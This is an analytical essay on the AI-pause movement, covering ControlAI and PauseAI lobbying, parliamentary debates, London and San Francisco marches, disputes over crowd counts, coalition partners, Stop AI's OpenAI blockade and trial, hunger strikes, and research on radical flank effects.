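| People's Pledge, for a referendum on the EU | 87 | 12 months | 3 to 5 | 17 to 29 |
| The Big Ask, for a climate change law | 412 | 3.5 years | 10 to 20 | 6 to 12 |

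ControlAI recruited politicians quickly, especially for a group with an unfamiliar subject and no insiders. But the figures for Zero Hour, which relies on pressure from constituents, don't support lgonza's claim that briefings get more signatures per staff member than grassroots campaigning does. By that measure, Zero Hour did better than ControlAI if it had one parliamentary employee and worse if it had two. Its volunteers also did a lot of work that the staff count omits.

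In ControlAI's campaign, briefings clearly worked better than emails. British subscribers to its mailing list sent over 10,000 emails, and lgonza estimates that these produced five to ten signatures, or one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails. Some emails may also have made an MP more willing to accept a meeting, which this estimate doesn't count.

The Big Ask looks least efficient in the table but achieved the most. Friends of the Earth ran it from 2005, and around 200,000 people wrote to their MPs. MPs signed a parliamentary motion, which commits them to little, but a climate bill was in the government's programme within 18 months and became law in 2008. Many other organisations also campaigned for the bill, and most politicians already accepted that climate change was real. Even so, the comparison is a reason to judge lobbying by what parliament does afterwards as well as by how efficiently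 a campaign gains signatures.

Most of ControlAI's supporters are backbenchers, but British ministers decide what goes into government bills. From late 2024 to late 2025, AI companies and their allies had at least 530 recorded meetings with ministers about AI, and ControlAI had about one, according to lgonza. Experiments on professional lobbying are less encouraging than Bergan's. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2024) reports four field experiments in two American state legislatures, none of which detected an effect on legislators. Briefing an MP on a new subject may work better than holding another meeting about a familiar one, but nobody has tested this for AI by randomly choosing which politicians to brief.

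### Debates and conferences inside parliaments

PauseAI's British chapter proposed a debate on AI safety held in December 2025 in Westminster Hall, a second debating chamber where MPs discuss a subject without voting on laws. By its own account, the chapter helped to organise the debate, wrote a memo that went to every MP and drafted some of the speeches. Several speakers had already signed its open letter to Demis Hassabis. The debate is therefore a poor guide to what MPs would have said without help, but it is good evidence that a chapter with a tiny staff can get its arguments into the parliamentary record.

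The chapter hoped to build on these contacts by proposing changes to a government bill on cyber security. One would create a way to tell the UK's AI Security Institute about cyberattacks that use AI in new ways. In March 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel put forward an amendment to the same bill. It was drafted with ControlAI's input and would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Eleven MPs from three parties co-sponsored it, and the House of Commons had not yet considered it when lgonza wrote about it that spring. The House of Lords had held two debates on superintelligence in January, which lgonza counts among the campaign's results.

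In February 2026 PauseAI held a conference in the European Parliament with Ondřej Kolář, a member of the parliament. Stuart Russell gave the main speech, and the panels included politicians from four political families. Eight of the parliament's 720 members attended, along with aides and journalists.

Da Rui and Fournes claim that the conference led Brando Benifei, one of the two members who steered the EU's AI Act through the parliament, to make a new suggestion about the act's code of practice. The code is a set of voluntary commitments for companies that make general-purpose AI models. In their account, Benifei proposed extending it towards conditional restrictions on developing models beyond certain levels of capability, which would be a step towards a pause.

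The British chapter, which organised the event, gives a milder account, in which Benifei argued that the code could be extended to cover how companies use their models internally before release. A company could follow such a rule and still train ever more powerful systems. He may have made both points, but neither account quotes him or shows that he hadn't thought of the idea before he arrived. He had spent years on the AI Act and was a speaker at the event, so he probably came with his own views. The organisers can fairly say that they gave an influential politician a platform for ideas close to theirs, but they need better evidence for their claim that they changed his mind.

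### What politicians notice

Da Rui and Fournes take their idea of a constituency that politicians can "see and count" from the sociologist Charles Tilly. In *Social Movements, 1768–2004* (2004), Tilly argued that movements try to show the authorities four qualities:

- **Worthiness** means that the participants seem respectable and deserve a hearing. Sober clothes and the presence of clergy or parents with children are traditional signs of it.
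- **Unity** means that they want the same thing. Marchers show it with matching banners, slogans and songs.
- **Numbers** are signatures, messages from constituents and people in the street.
- **Commitment** means that they will put up with some cost, such as marching in bad weather.

Each way of lobbying displays some of these qualities better than others. A rough scoring might look like this:

| Method | Worthiness | Unity | Numbers | Commitment |
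|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails through Activoice or Muster | Low, since the office learns little about the sender | High, since the messages ask for the same thing | Potentially high | Low |
| Volunteers meeting their own representative | High, especially in a mixed group | High if they agree on one request beforehand | Low | High |
| Briefings by professional staff | High, through expertise | High | Low | Low, since the staff are paid |
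| Conferences and debates in parliament | High, through well-known speakers | Mixed, since speakers have their own views | Low | Moderate |

Da Rui and Fournes want to combine the methods, using mass emails to show numbers and experienced volunteers to show worthiness. For this to work, a politician has to notice that the emails and the volunteers come from the same movement. If a chapter emails twenty politicians and its volunteers meet five others, each politician sees only the emails or only the volunteers. A chapter could instead choose one MP, ask forty constituents to write in the same month, and then send three of them to meet the MP. The MP's office would already have heard about AI from constituents, unlike the Australian staffer who said nobody had ever raised it.

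A government can also act without a constituency. The CeSIA member who commented on da Rui and Fournes' post cited the American administration's ban on Anthropic's model Fable, which no visible public movement had demanded. The commenter suspected that people with contacts in the White House had much more influence than a mass movement would, and thought opinion surveys could already show legislators that voters were worried. Da Rui and Fournes themselves note that countries agreed on past moratoria, such as the one on human cloning, without a strong constituency behind them.

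Fournes conceded that it would be too strong to say policymakers never move without public pressure. But he argued that a lasting international pause would require it, because a pause would go against the interests of a rich industry and of governments that want to lead in AI. Cloning had no comparable industry behind it. He also argued that if a president acts overnight without public support, the next can undo it just as quickly. If he is right, White House contacts may be enough to get a model banned, but a treaty that has to outlast several governments would need voters in each country who notice when their government tries to leave it.

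## Marches and the coalitions behind them

A march shows public support to journalists, passers-by and people who worry about AI but think they are the only ones, whereas a constituent's letter reaches only one office. PauseAI, allies of its British chapter and the San Francisco group Stop the AI Race have all held marches, though the crowds were small by the standards of almost any other cause.

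### Organising a lawful protest

Organisers choose a place that fits the demand. In June 2025 PauseAI held a mock trial of Google DeepMind outside the company's London office, accusing it of releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without keeping its promises about how it would assess the model's risks. For the march of 28 February 2026, PauseAI's sign-up page asked the heads of AI companies to say publicly that they would support a pause if every other company and country also paused and independent auditors checked. OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind all have offices around King's Cross station, so marchers could walk from one to the next. PauseAI UK, which wanted tighter regulation, led people from the BBC to the prime minister's office in Downing Street on 21 November, A News reported.

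A chief executive can meet the February demand with one sentence, which makes it winnable, and volunteers need some victories to keep going. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind had already told a journalist that he would support such a pause, so the sign-up page read "one down, two to go", the two being the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. But Hassabis's answer left DeepMind free to continue for as long as any rival did.

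The four large marches of 2026 all took place on Saturdays, when most people are free but the offices along the route are largely empty. Weekday protests attract fewer people but can respond more quickly to the news. PauseAI UK gathered at the gates of Downing Street on Tuesday 15 September, within days of Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. Evan Hubinger, another researcher there, had just put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%, according to IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026). Organisers can't time a march to the news when it takes months to plan. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was major news in the week of the February march, but the marchers Transformer's reporter asked about it hadn't been following the story. The reporter took this as a sign that the invitation had reached well beyond people who keep up with AI policy.

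The law also makes small, quick protests easier to organise. Under the Public Order Act 1986, the organisers of a protest march in England must normally give the police at least six clear days' written notice of the date, time, route and their names. A stationary rally generally needs no notice. American cities usually require a permit for a march on the road, but not for one that keeps to the pavement and obeys the traffic lights. PauseAI promised that the February march would be non-violent, legal and "liaised with the police", so that families would feel able to come. This promise probably makes more people willing to march, because an arrest would have much worse consequences for a parent or a foreign student than for a committed activist.

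People sign up more readily for a talk than for a protest, so the British chapter likes to hold a conference and a protest around the same time. It asks everyone who registers for one to register for the other. In June 2025, about 60 volunteers came to London for PauseCon, which included the protest outside DeepMind. About 60 people protested, so the conference may have supplied most of the crowd, including volunteers who had flown in.

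Early registrations are a poor guide to a march's final size. Just over three weeks before the February march, 92 people had registered on its page, less than a third of the eventual crowd. Others came through partner groups, and flyers bring in a few more. When Joseph Miller, the British chapter's director, handed out flyers at Brixton tube station in the autumn of 2026, someone came over to talk every few minutes. He called it "the easiest flyering we've ever done", in an account carried by Formosa Deportiva. Most of the people who came over were worried about schools and sloppy office work, while younger ones were more likely to mention extinction.

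At each stop in February, a host warmed up the crowd before the guest speakers. Outside Meta's office, she asked whether people trusted technology companies with their jobs, their data and their children, and the crowd shouted "no" each time. Rachael Kent, an academic who had won a class action against Apple over its App Store prices, attacked corporate power and hardly mentioned AI. Irina Tavera, PauseAI's organising director, warned about autonomous weapons and argued that governments could cooperate on AI as they had on nuclear weapons. Transformer's reporter heard PauseAI's leaders talk about existential risk, but one supporter complained that PauseAI's speaker had never mentioned extinction. Several people spoke for PauseAI in different places, so the supporter may have heard a different speech.

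PauseAI (2026) issued a press release the same day with a headcount, the demand, quotations and a link to photographs. The organisers then had to give people something to do next. The Hindustan Times reported that Aleesa Carbo, a student and AI researcher at the July march in San Francisco, thought protests alone might change little but could prompt people to contact their representatives. No organiser seems to have published how many marchers did so. Pull the Plug's sign-up form for a later march includes a postcode field, which would let the group match each marcher to an MP, and a choice of jobs such as outreach, fundraising and filming.

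Passers-by are harder to follow up. A volunteer from the climate group Extinction Rebellion describes a lawyer who walked alongside the February march and asked what it wanted. He used AI every day to draft documents, admitted that it sometimes wrote better than he did, and was worried about his job. They agreed that society should talk about this now. A conversation like that is useful to a campaign only if somebody hands over a link or takes down an email address.

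### Counting the crowd

Reports of the main protests differ widely on how many people came.

| Protest | Lowest figure | Highest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, London, June 2025 | "A few dozen" | About 60 |
| King's Cross, London, 28 February 2026 | About 300 | "Thousands" |
| San Francisco, 21 March 2026 | "Dozens" | About 200 |
| San Francisco, 11 July 2026 | Over 200 | About 400 |
| Downing Street, London, 21 November 2026 | "Hundreds" | About 1,000 |

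The February turnout figures differ partly because they count different things. Transformer estimated 300 people at the peak of the march, while Pull the Plug gave a figure of 500 for the whole day, including the assembly that followed. A whole-day total includes people who came only for the assembly, and it may count some people twice if the organisers add the two events together. It can still be a fair measure of how many people took part, but it isn't comparable with the peak of another march.

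The volunteer's claim of "thousands" in Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026) can't be excused in the same way. Even 2,000 people would have been more than six times the peak. She describes walking at the front for at least part of the way, where most of the crowd would have been behind her.

PauseAI's own figure, "more than 300", matches Transformer's and was used the longest. Nine months later, A News and Yeni Şafak both repeated it in wording very close to the press release's. Organisers have good reason to make sure the number they publish on the day is accurate, because journalists may keep using it for a long time.

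The organisers put the crowd at the March protest in San Francisco at about 200. Campbell (2026), reporting for a local television station in *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI*, described "dozens" outside Anthropic's headquarters. The march started there, so some people may have joined later.

Turnout at the November march is the least certain. A News and Yeni Şafak both wrote "hundreds", but they may share a source, since the marchers in Yeni Şafak's report spoke to the Turkish news agency Anadolu. The only numerical estimate comes from a correspondent of TASS, the Russian state news agency, who put the crowd at about 1,000, most of them young. The regional Russian outlet Подмосковье сегодня relayed it in *«Поставьте ИИ на паузу»* ("Put AI on pause"). The estimate could be right, but the article doesn't explain how the correspondent arrived at it, and Russian state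 media have an interest in showing discontent in London.

This uncertainty is avoidable with crowds of this size. A volunteer can film the march passing a fixed point and count heads from the video that evening. If PauseAI published the video with the number, journalists could check the count instead of trusting PauseAI or guessing. PauseAI would also know whether its claims to have set records were true. It called the February march the largest protest ever to focus specifically on AI. The July march in San Francisco either beat that record or fell well short of it, depending on which newspaper's count is correct.

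### Does attendance double every seven months?

The British chapter says attendance at its protests has doubled about every seven months since it began, though it calls the pattern "(very) roughly exponential". In *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026), Miller says that only he and one other person came to the first protest, in 2023, and that the chapter has since grown along "an exponential curve mimicking the curve of AI".

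If the crowd had doubled every seven months, the 60 people who came in June 2025 would have become about 130 by the following February. About 300 came, which means the crowd doubled every three and a half months.

Attendance growth from June to February looks faster than PauseAI claims, but PauseAI organised the June protest alone and shared the February march with other groups. By the chapter's own account, PauseAI and Pull the Plug each supplied about half the February crowd. If PauseAI's half was 150, its attendance had doubled about every six months, close to the rate it claims. The comparison is still shaky because PauseCon had brought in volunteers from abroad for the June protest.

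November should have been a good test, since PauseAI UK organised that march itself. But the prediction depends heavily on which earlier protest one starts from:

| Starting point | Crowd predicted for 21 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| 20 people in London, May 2024 | 400 |
| 60 people outside DeepMind, June 2025 | 310 |
| 150 people, PauseAI's half of the February march | 360 |
| 300 people, the whole February march | 710 |

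"Hundreds" is compatible with every row, so it can't confirm or refute the claim. TASS's figure of 1,000 would exceed all four predictions. The chapter had hoped its next big London protest would draw at least 600 people, twice as many as February's, and it reached that target only if TASS was roughly right.

Turnout in San Francisco is a partial check on the rule that attendance doubles every seven months. Under that rule, 200 marchers in March would have become about 290 in July. The San Francisco Chronicle's figure of over 200 implies almost no growth, while the highest estimate, 400, implies faster growth than the rule predicts. Weekday protests there in September and October drew about two dozen people each. A different group ran these events, so they don't contradict the British figures. But they do count against the chapter's explanation that AI progress itself brings people in, because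 AI progressed just as fast for people in San Francisco. Local organisers, partners and the day of the week seem to matter at least as much.

Concern can also grow without producing large marches. Foot reported that tens of thousands of people signed up to the campaign within days in September. Even if only 20,000 signed up and 1,000 people came in November, at most one in twenty of the new supporters marched. Some of them live far from London and could have helped the campaign in other ways.

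The chapter imagines a march of a million people in Westminster that forces the prime minister to open negotiations for a pause. Growing to that size from the 300 people who marched in February 2026 would take nearly twelve doublings, or until about the end of 2032. Many PauseAI supporters expect superintelligence well before then. The chapter's scenario therefore relies on an AI disaster that suddenly brings people out, with volunteers ready to announce a date and spread the sign-up page. If that is the plan, whether the next march has 400 or 700 people matters less than how many trained stewards and local organisers the chapter would have when the disaster happened.

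### Sharing a march with Pull the Plug

PauseAI would probably have had a much smaller crowd in February without Pull the Plug, which Frieda Lurken and Harry Atkinson had set up only a few months earlier. Lurken had helped found Extinction Rebellion, and Atkinson was a former film story editor. Lurken told Transformer that campaigners didn't have to choose between present harms and future dangers, and that the two sides needed each other to have any effect. Assemble, which promotes citizens' assemblies, and the youth group Mad Youth Organise also took part.

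Each main partner gained something it lacked. PauseAI got roughly 150 more marchers, speakers who could reach other audiences, and a record turnout. Pull the Plug introduced itself to the press at the biggest AI protest Britain had seen, alongside an organisation that already had volunteers in London and some experience of running protests. The day ended with an assembly, the method of decision-making that Pull the Plug and Assemble exist to promote.

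The partners agreed on less than the joint banner suggested. Maxime Fournes, PauseAI's chief executive, told the crowd outside DeepMind that groups with different concerns had all reached the same conclusion, "slow down". Almost everyone there could support slowing down, which is not the same demand as a pause.

This difference is central to the dispute over the closing assembly, where da Rui and Fournes say people who had come about present harms "converged" on a pause. The sign-up page supports the attendee who rejected their account. More than three weeks before the march, it set out the demand under the heading "PauseAI's Demand" and described the assembly as a chance to reflect on how AI makes people feel and how to make it better. Anyone who had read the page or listened to the speeches knew what the organisers wanted before the assembly began. Extinction Rebellion's volunteer remembers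 a conversation about fears, hopes and safeguards, and doesn't mention a decision.

Her account gives PauseAI some support, because she writes that the marchers "were asking for a pause". But she wants a pause long enough for people to decide together what to build, while PauseAI wants one that lasts until developers know how to make advanced AI safe. The two pauses could end years apart. A citizens' assembly might approve new training before the safety problem was solved, or it might reject a system that would put too many people out of work, even if researchers considered it safe.

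PauseAI could measure how much marchers' views converge by asking each marcher to tick the demands they support on an anonymous slip on arrival, and again on an identical slip after the assembly. If more people ticked a pause the second time, and said what they thought it meant, da Rui and Fournes would have good evidence for a claim that currently rests on their impression.

By the autumn, PauseAI UK and Pull the Plug were organising separate marches. PauseAI UK's set off from near the BBC on 21 November, and Pull the Plug planned its own from the same place for 5 December. Pull the Plug's *Let People Control AI* invites anyone concerned about AI, offers pay-what-you-can buses and promises another assembly. It lists harms including misinformation, surveillance, copying of creative work and damage to the environment, with particular attention to women, racialised people and trans people,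 but doesn't mention extinction or a pause. People who register through the group's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* can join a climate, anti-racist, LGBTQ+, trade union or student bloc.

Neither group has publicly explained why they didn't repeat the joint march, but their methods had diverged. Pull the Plug took up direct action, such as interrupting industry events, and Fournes called such tactics "extremely counterproductive". PauseAI has a rule against allying with groups whose tactics it expects to undermine its long-term aims. Holding two marches in two weeks may divide the available marchers, though some people who would attend one would never have attended the other.

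### Data centres, artists and churches

Data-centre opponents are the largest group of potential allies. Action to Protect Rural Scotland, a century-old charity better known for defending green belts, grew its list of supporters from 400 to 4,000 as developers planned at least 21 data centres in Scotland. Its director calls this "a campaign of nerds" because supporters study cooling systems and the power grid and file freedom of information requests. The environment was also one of the most common subjects at the February march. Global Action Plan, which coordinated several protests against British data centres that weekend, supported the march. In the United States, protesters gathered in September outside a G20 event in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, where Sam Altman said that AI would need much more infrastructure (Fortune, 2026).

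Fournes thinks data centres are an effective recruiting issue because they are a "very physical, concrete object of protest". Superintelligence, by contrast, doesn't exist yet and has no site where people can protest. Local opponents of data centres can also win a definite result, such as the refusal of a planning application.

Local victories against data centres help PauseAI only indirectly. Companies need enormous computing power to train frontier models, so widespread refusals to allow new data centres could slow them down, but a single refusal may just move the project to another county or country. A developer could also win over the neighbours by using less water or paying for a new power line, and then train whatever it liked. A pause also wouldn't close the data centres that people already live beside.

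Such an alliance also puts PauseAI's reputation at risk. Da Rui and Fournes write that parts of the industry are trying to portray local data-centre opponents as saboteurs or foreign plants, which gives PauseAI another reason to avoid looking like a rebel group. But it can hardly distance itself from general hostility to AI when that hostility brings many people to a joint march.

Artists joined the February march for their own reasons. Among them were three picture-book authors and illustrators, one of whom had spent six hours making a flag that read "AI is the thief of everything". A musician suggested licensing AI so that people could use it only for legitimate purposes. A copyright settlement might satisfy the illustrators, and a licensing scheme the musician, without slowing frontier development. Unions might likewise be satisfied if employers promise to consult them before automating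 jobs. These partners can march with PauseAI in good faith and still leave once their own demands are met. PauseAI's French chapter signed up six partner organisations for its jobs campaign, a looser arrangement that lets them work on one shared concern without endorsing the chapter's other positions.

Opposition to military AI may be a more durable link between the camps. People can oppose autonomous weapons for what they do now or for what a more capable system might do with them later, and both objections support the case for international rules. Unpublished research by Social Change Lab, seen by a Transformer reporter, found that autonomous weapons were the issue most likely to make the public view AI as a threat. The finding doesn't show that people would march about it.

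Broad coalitions also put some people off. Sloan (2026) writes in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* that he joined the July march because he admired its precise demand for a conditional pause. He would have stayed at home if the march had been about the "diffuse concept" that AI is bad. He is only one marcher, but organisers who add causes to attract new groups should expect to lose a few people like him.

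Religious and conservative allies are the hardest to fit into a march like Pull the Plug's. PauseAI says it chooses language and partners acceptable across the mainstream political spectrum, and da Rui and Fournes are encouraged that Pope Leo XIV devoted his first encyclical to AI and human dignity. Yet Transformer's long report of the February march describes environmentalists, artists and technologists, but no church or conservative group. People who worry about AI because of their faith might feel out of place in a march made up of progressive blocs.

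The American Federation of Teachers and the Congress of Christian Leaders could both endorse the Pro-Human AI Declaration of 2026 because they only had to accept its text, not march behind each other's banners. But a joint endorsement does not bring people out to march. A campaign that wants both broad endorsement and public turnout could ask a church, a union and a PauseAI group in the same town to hold separate events in the same week, each with its own speakers, and to send the local representative the same one-line demand.

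## Civil disobedience and hunger strikes

Stop AI's members break the law openly and wait for the police, while PauseAI arranges its marches with the police in advance. Between October 2024 and February 2025, Stop AI members repeatedly blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices in San Francisco. One blockade led to a trial, and some of those who took part in it were already facing charges over earlier ones.

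### The blockade and the subpoena

On 22 February 2025, Guido Reichstadter ran a steel chain through the handles of OpenAI's front door and padlocked it. He and several others then sat down in front of the door. Officers told the protesters they could continue from the public pavement a few feet away, but the group refused to move. Stop AI had announced that at least six people would risk arrest, and police arrested three, according to Fox 11 Los Angeles' *'Stop AI' organization protest outside OpenAI headquarters*.

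Levy (2025), in *Trial for Stop-AI activists begins*, describes the chaining as an attempt to stop employees from going to work. But KQED reported that it happened on a Saturday, when the offices were closed, so the blockade can hardly have slowed OpenAI's research. It led to a court case, which the defendants wanted to use for publicity. Reichstadter, his co-founder Sam Kirchner and Wynd Kaufmyn, a retired computer science teacher, readily admitted obstructing the company. Stop AI said the trial would be the first time a jury of ordinary people considered whether AI threatens humanity with extinction.

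The case brought the group its widest publicity on 3 November 2025, when Sam Altman appeared on stage in San Francisco with the basketball coach Steve Kerr. A man climbed onto the stage and announced that he had a subpoena ordering Altman to testify. The host took the paper, security led the man out and the audience booed him. Stop AI claimed credit, but the man was an investigator from the city's Public Defender's Office, which represents defendants who can't afford a lawyer. The office had already tried to reach Altman at OpenAI's headquarters and through the company's online portal, according to *Sam Altman apparently subpoenaed moments into SF talk with Steve Kerr* (Simon and Council, 2025).

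Altman's lawyers asked the court to cancel the subpoena, and a judge did so in December. Kaufmyn hoped to have it reissued, but Altman doesn't seem to have testified.

By then the three defendants were no longer acting together. Kirchner, whom Stop AI had recently expelled, missed a hearing on 21 November, and the judge issued a warrant for his arrest. On 4 December Reichstadter returned to OpenAI's offices, apparently in breach of a court order, and police arrested him again. The court postponed the trial to 5 December and then to 29 January. It opened later in 2026, with Kaufmyn as the only defendant.

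### The necessity defence

About 20 members of Stop AI, most dressed in red, held a press conference on the steps of City Hall an hour before Kaufmyn was due in court. Gazetteer SF reported in *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* that it was the only news outlet to respond to the group's press release. Kaufmyn blamed the court for giving her only a few days' notice.

Her lawyer, Rose Mishaan, relied on the necessity defence, which excuses a crime committed to prevent a more serious harm. California's standard jury instructions list six requirements, and the defendant has to show that each was more likely met than not. Some were much harder for Kaufmyn than others:

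| Requirement | How it applied to the blockade |
|---|---|
| She acted in an emergency to prevent serious harm | Hard. She feared extinction within one to three years, which is soon but not immediate |
| She had no adequate legal alternative | Hard. She could have protested from the pavement or lobbied |
| She didn't create a greater danger than the one she was trying to prevent | Easier. A chained door is a small danger compared with extinction |
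| She truly believed that the blockade was necessary | Easier. She was willing to go to jail for it |
| A reasonable person would have believed the same | Hard. Chaining a closed office on a Saturday was unlikely to prevent anything |
| She hadn't substantially contributed to the emergency | Easy |

Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist, testified for the defence that companies should have to give rigorous safety guarantees before they develop more capable AI. The jury convicted Kaufmyn in June 2026. She was surprised, given Russell's testimony, and later said she had felt grief because her peers didn't understand the danger.

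The verdict doesn't show that the jurors dismissed the danger of AI. Jurors don't have to give reasons, and one who accepted everything Russell said about AI could still have thought that Kaufmyn had legal ways to protest. Russell's knowledge of AI qualified him to testify about the risk, but not about whether a padlock would reduce it.

A similar strategy succeeded in England in 2008, when a jury acquitted six Greenpeace activists who had damaged the Kingsnorth coal power station. The climate scientist James Hansen testified for them. They relied on a different rule, which excuses damage done to protect other property, and the power station was already emitting carbon dioxide, whereas Kaufmyn had to persuade jurors about systems that didn't exist yet.

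American courts have been less encouraging to protesters. In *United States v. Schoon* (1991), a federal appeal court ruled out the necessity defence for people who break one law to protest against something else, partly because they can always ask Congress to act. That ruling doesn't bind California's courts, but a state appeal court also rejected the defence for an animal rights activist charged over a trespass. However, it held that the jury should have heard about his honest but mistaken belief that necessity made the trespass legal, as Duane Morris' *California Court of Appeal Rejects “Necessity Defense” in Animal Rights Trespass Case* explains. He had obtained legal opinions from a law professor and a former prosecutor beforehand.

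### What the blockade cost

The San Francisco District Attorney's *JURY CONVICTS WOMAN OF TRESPASSING AND INTERFERING WITH BUSINESS AFTER CHAINING DOORS* reports convictions on four misdemeanour counts: interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to interfere with a business, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse at a riot. The last offence does not require a riot, because it also covers people who ignore an order to leave an unlawful assembly.

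It is less certain that all four convictions still stand. According to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*, Mishaan said Judge Michael Begert had dismissed the count of interfering with a business on First Amendment free-speech grounds. The prosecutors' announcement doesn't contradict her, because they published it before the sentencing. In August, IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* still listed four convictions but attributed the list to the prosecutors. The dismissal is plausible, but the only public evidence for it is the defence lawyer's word.

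Begert sentenced Kaufmyn to 14 days in jail, but she had to serve only seven because of the usual credit for time spent there. She also owed fines and fees, which she could work off with 128 hours of community service, and had to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters. Mishaan planned to challenge the stay-away order. Kaufmyn, by then 69, went to jail on 14 August.

Other San Francisco protesters have faced very different penalties for blocking bridges. People who closed the Bay Bridge in 2023 got a fine and five hours of community service, according to defence lawyers quoted in CBS News' *Pro-Palestinian protesters who blocked Golden Gate Bridge convicted of misdemeanor charges*. Seven who blocked the Golden Gate Bridge for four hours in 2024 faced up to 15 years in prison on a conspiracy charge, though the jury couldn't agree on it. Kaufmyn's sentence was far lighter than what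 those seven had faced, but it was heavy compared with the Bay Bridge penalty, given that she had blocked one door on a day when nobody was working.

Her jailing drew far more attention than the opening of her trial. News outlets abroad reported it, and in *AI Safety Protester Jailed*, Khan (2026) condemned it on behalf of a human rights group. NDTV quoted the AI researcher David Krueger, who thought she might be remembered as "the Rosa Parks of AI risk". It introduced him as an academic expert, but he had also spoken at Stop AI's press conference before the trial, and Stop AI's press coordinator described his non-profit, Evitable, as loosely affiliated with the group.

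Supporters also called Kaufmyn the first person jailed over a protest against AI. She may be the first to serve a sentence for one, but officers had already held Reichstadter without bond in San Francisco's county jail in December 2025. Her sentence also came when AI risk was already in the news, weeks after over 1,000 employees of AI companies had called for tools to slow development. Without her case, some of the coverage would probably have gone to another story about AI.

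It is unclear what became of the charges against Reichstadter. Another case may follow in Washington, where police removed 13 students from OpenAI's lobbying office on 10 August 2026 after a two-hour sit-in (Wilkins, 2026, *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office*).

### The hunger strikes of September 2025

A hunger striker usually breaks no law and puts only their own health at risk. In early September 2025, Reichstadter stopped eating outside Anthropic's headquarters, taking only water, electrolytes and vitamins. He had once fasted for two weeks over climate change. He wanted the company's head, Dario Amodei, to meet him, acknowledge the existential risk from AI and call for an end to its development. In Futurism's *Defiance AI-o*, he said he would also accept a face-to-face explanation of why Amodei wouldn't stop.

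A few days later, Michaël Trazzi began a strike outside Google DeepMind in London, and Denys Sheremet joined him. Trazzi made a smaller demand, that Demis Hassabis publicly promise DeepMind would release no new frontier models if its rivals promised the same, according to Particle.news' *Hunger Strikes at Anthropic and DeepMind Push for Coordinated Pause*, a short digest of other outlets' reporting.

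The San Francisco Standard (2025) reported that Trazzi stopped after about a week, when he fainted and two doctors advised him to eat. Sheremet continued without him. Reichstadter ended his strike after 30 days because, he said, his body was beginning to shut down. Amodei had not responded by then.

Hassabis later said he would support a pause if everyone else joined, which is close to what Trazzi had wanted, but there is no evidence that the strike influenced him.

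The strikes had a clearer effect on other activists. Trazzi and Sheremet followed Reichstadter's example within days, protesting on another continent, and Trazzi went on to found Stop the AI Race. At his marches in 2026, hundreds of people made much the same conditional demand that he and Sheremet had made during their fast. Reichstadter went back to civil disobedience, and in late 2026 Elliot Callender began another hunger strike outside Anthropic.

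Hunger strikes put the most pressure on opponents who would be blamed for a death. A prison is responsible for its prisoners, and a government that lets one starve may face riots. Anthropic had no such duty towards Reichstadter, who was protesting on the pavement, and it could reasonably expect him to stop before he died. Meeting his demand would also have ended Anthropic's main business.

*Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why companies can ignore such protests. It examines 43 disputes in which people made demands of those who build, use or regulate AI. Outcomes depended partly on how tangible the harm was, whether it could be traced to someone, how much the target would have to give up, and whether anybody could enforce a change. All four factors worked against the hunger strikers. Google employees, by contrast, protested against Project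 Maven, a specific military contract that the company could drop while keeping the rest of its business. Pi and colleagues chose prominent, well-documented cases, so their study can't show how often protest succeeds.

### Do radicals help the moderates?

Even if OpenAI and Anthropic ignore Stop AI, its protests could change how people see PauseAI. Sociologists call it the radical flank effect when a more extreme group raises or lowers support for moderate groups with a similar aim. The radical group might make moderates look reasonable or make the whole movement look dangerous.

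Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff (2020), in *The activist's dilemma*, studied how extreme tactics affect support for the group that uses them. In six experiments, they described protests to participants and varied how extreme the tactics were. The movements included animal rights, opposition to Donald Trump and opposition to abortion, and the extreme tactics included blocking highways and vandalism. In all six experiments, participants supported a movement less when it used extreme tactics, and in five they also became less supportive of its cause. This seemed to be because they identified less with the protesters. Participants' own politics made little difference.

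Two of the same researchers then studied how radical groups affect support for moderate ones. In *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) ran two online experiments with 2,772 people, one about animal rights and the other about climate change. Participants read about a moderate group and a second group in the same movement. In some versions, the second group had radical tactics or demands. Radical tactics, such as destroying property, increased support for the moderates, who looked less extreme by comparison. Radical demands alone had no such effect.

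These findings are compatible because the same protest can reduce support for one group and increase it for another. If they apply to AI, a Stop AI blockade would reduce support for Stop AI and might increase support for PauseAI. Stop AI's demand for a permanent ban would do little to increase support for PauseAI without the blockades.

The best-known evidence from a real protest concerns Just Stop Oil, a British climate group that disrupted traffic on London's M25 motorway in November 2022. For *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations*, Ostarek and colleagues (2024) surveyed a representative sample of 1,415 members of the British public before and after the campaign. Support for Friends of the Earth, a much more moderate group, rose from about 50% to 53%. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to identify more with Friends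 of the Earth.

There was no control group unexposed to the campaign, so other climate news, such as coverage of the UN's annual climate summit that month, may explain part of the rise. The link with awareness of Just Stop Oil makes a radical flank effect more likely but doesn't prove it, because people who start following climate news may hear more about both groups.

### From climate to AI

These results may not apply to AI, mainly because few people have heard of either group. Friends of the Earth had been campaigning in Britain for about 50 years when Just Stop Oil blocked the M25, so people already had a moderate group to compare it with. In the experiments, the researchers supplied the comparison by describing both groups. Somebody who reads about Kaufmyn's padlock may never have heard of PauseAI, and may assume that everyone who worries about extinction uses such tactics. Feinberg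 and colleagues' finding that extreme tactics can reduce support for the cause itself is more relevant to that reader.

The effect may also be too small to matter. Suppose one person in fifty hears about a Stop AI blockade and reacts as strongly as the British public seems to have reacted to Just Stop Oil. Support for PauseAI would then rise by about 0.05 percentage points across the country. No ordinary survey could detect a rise or fall of that size.

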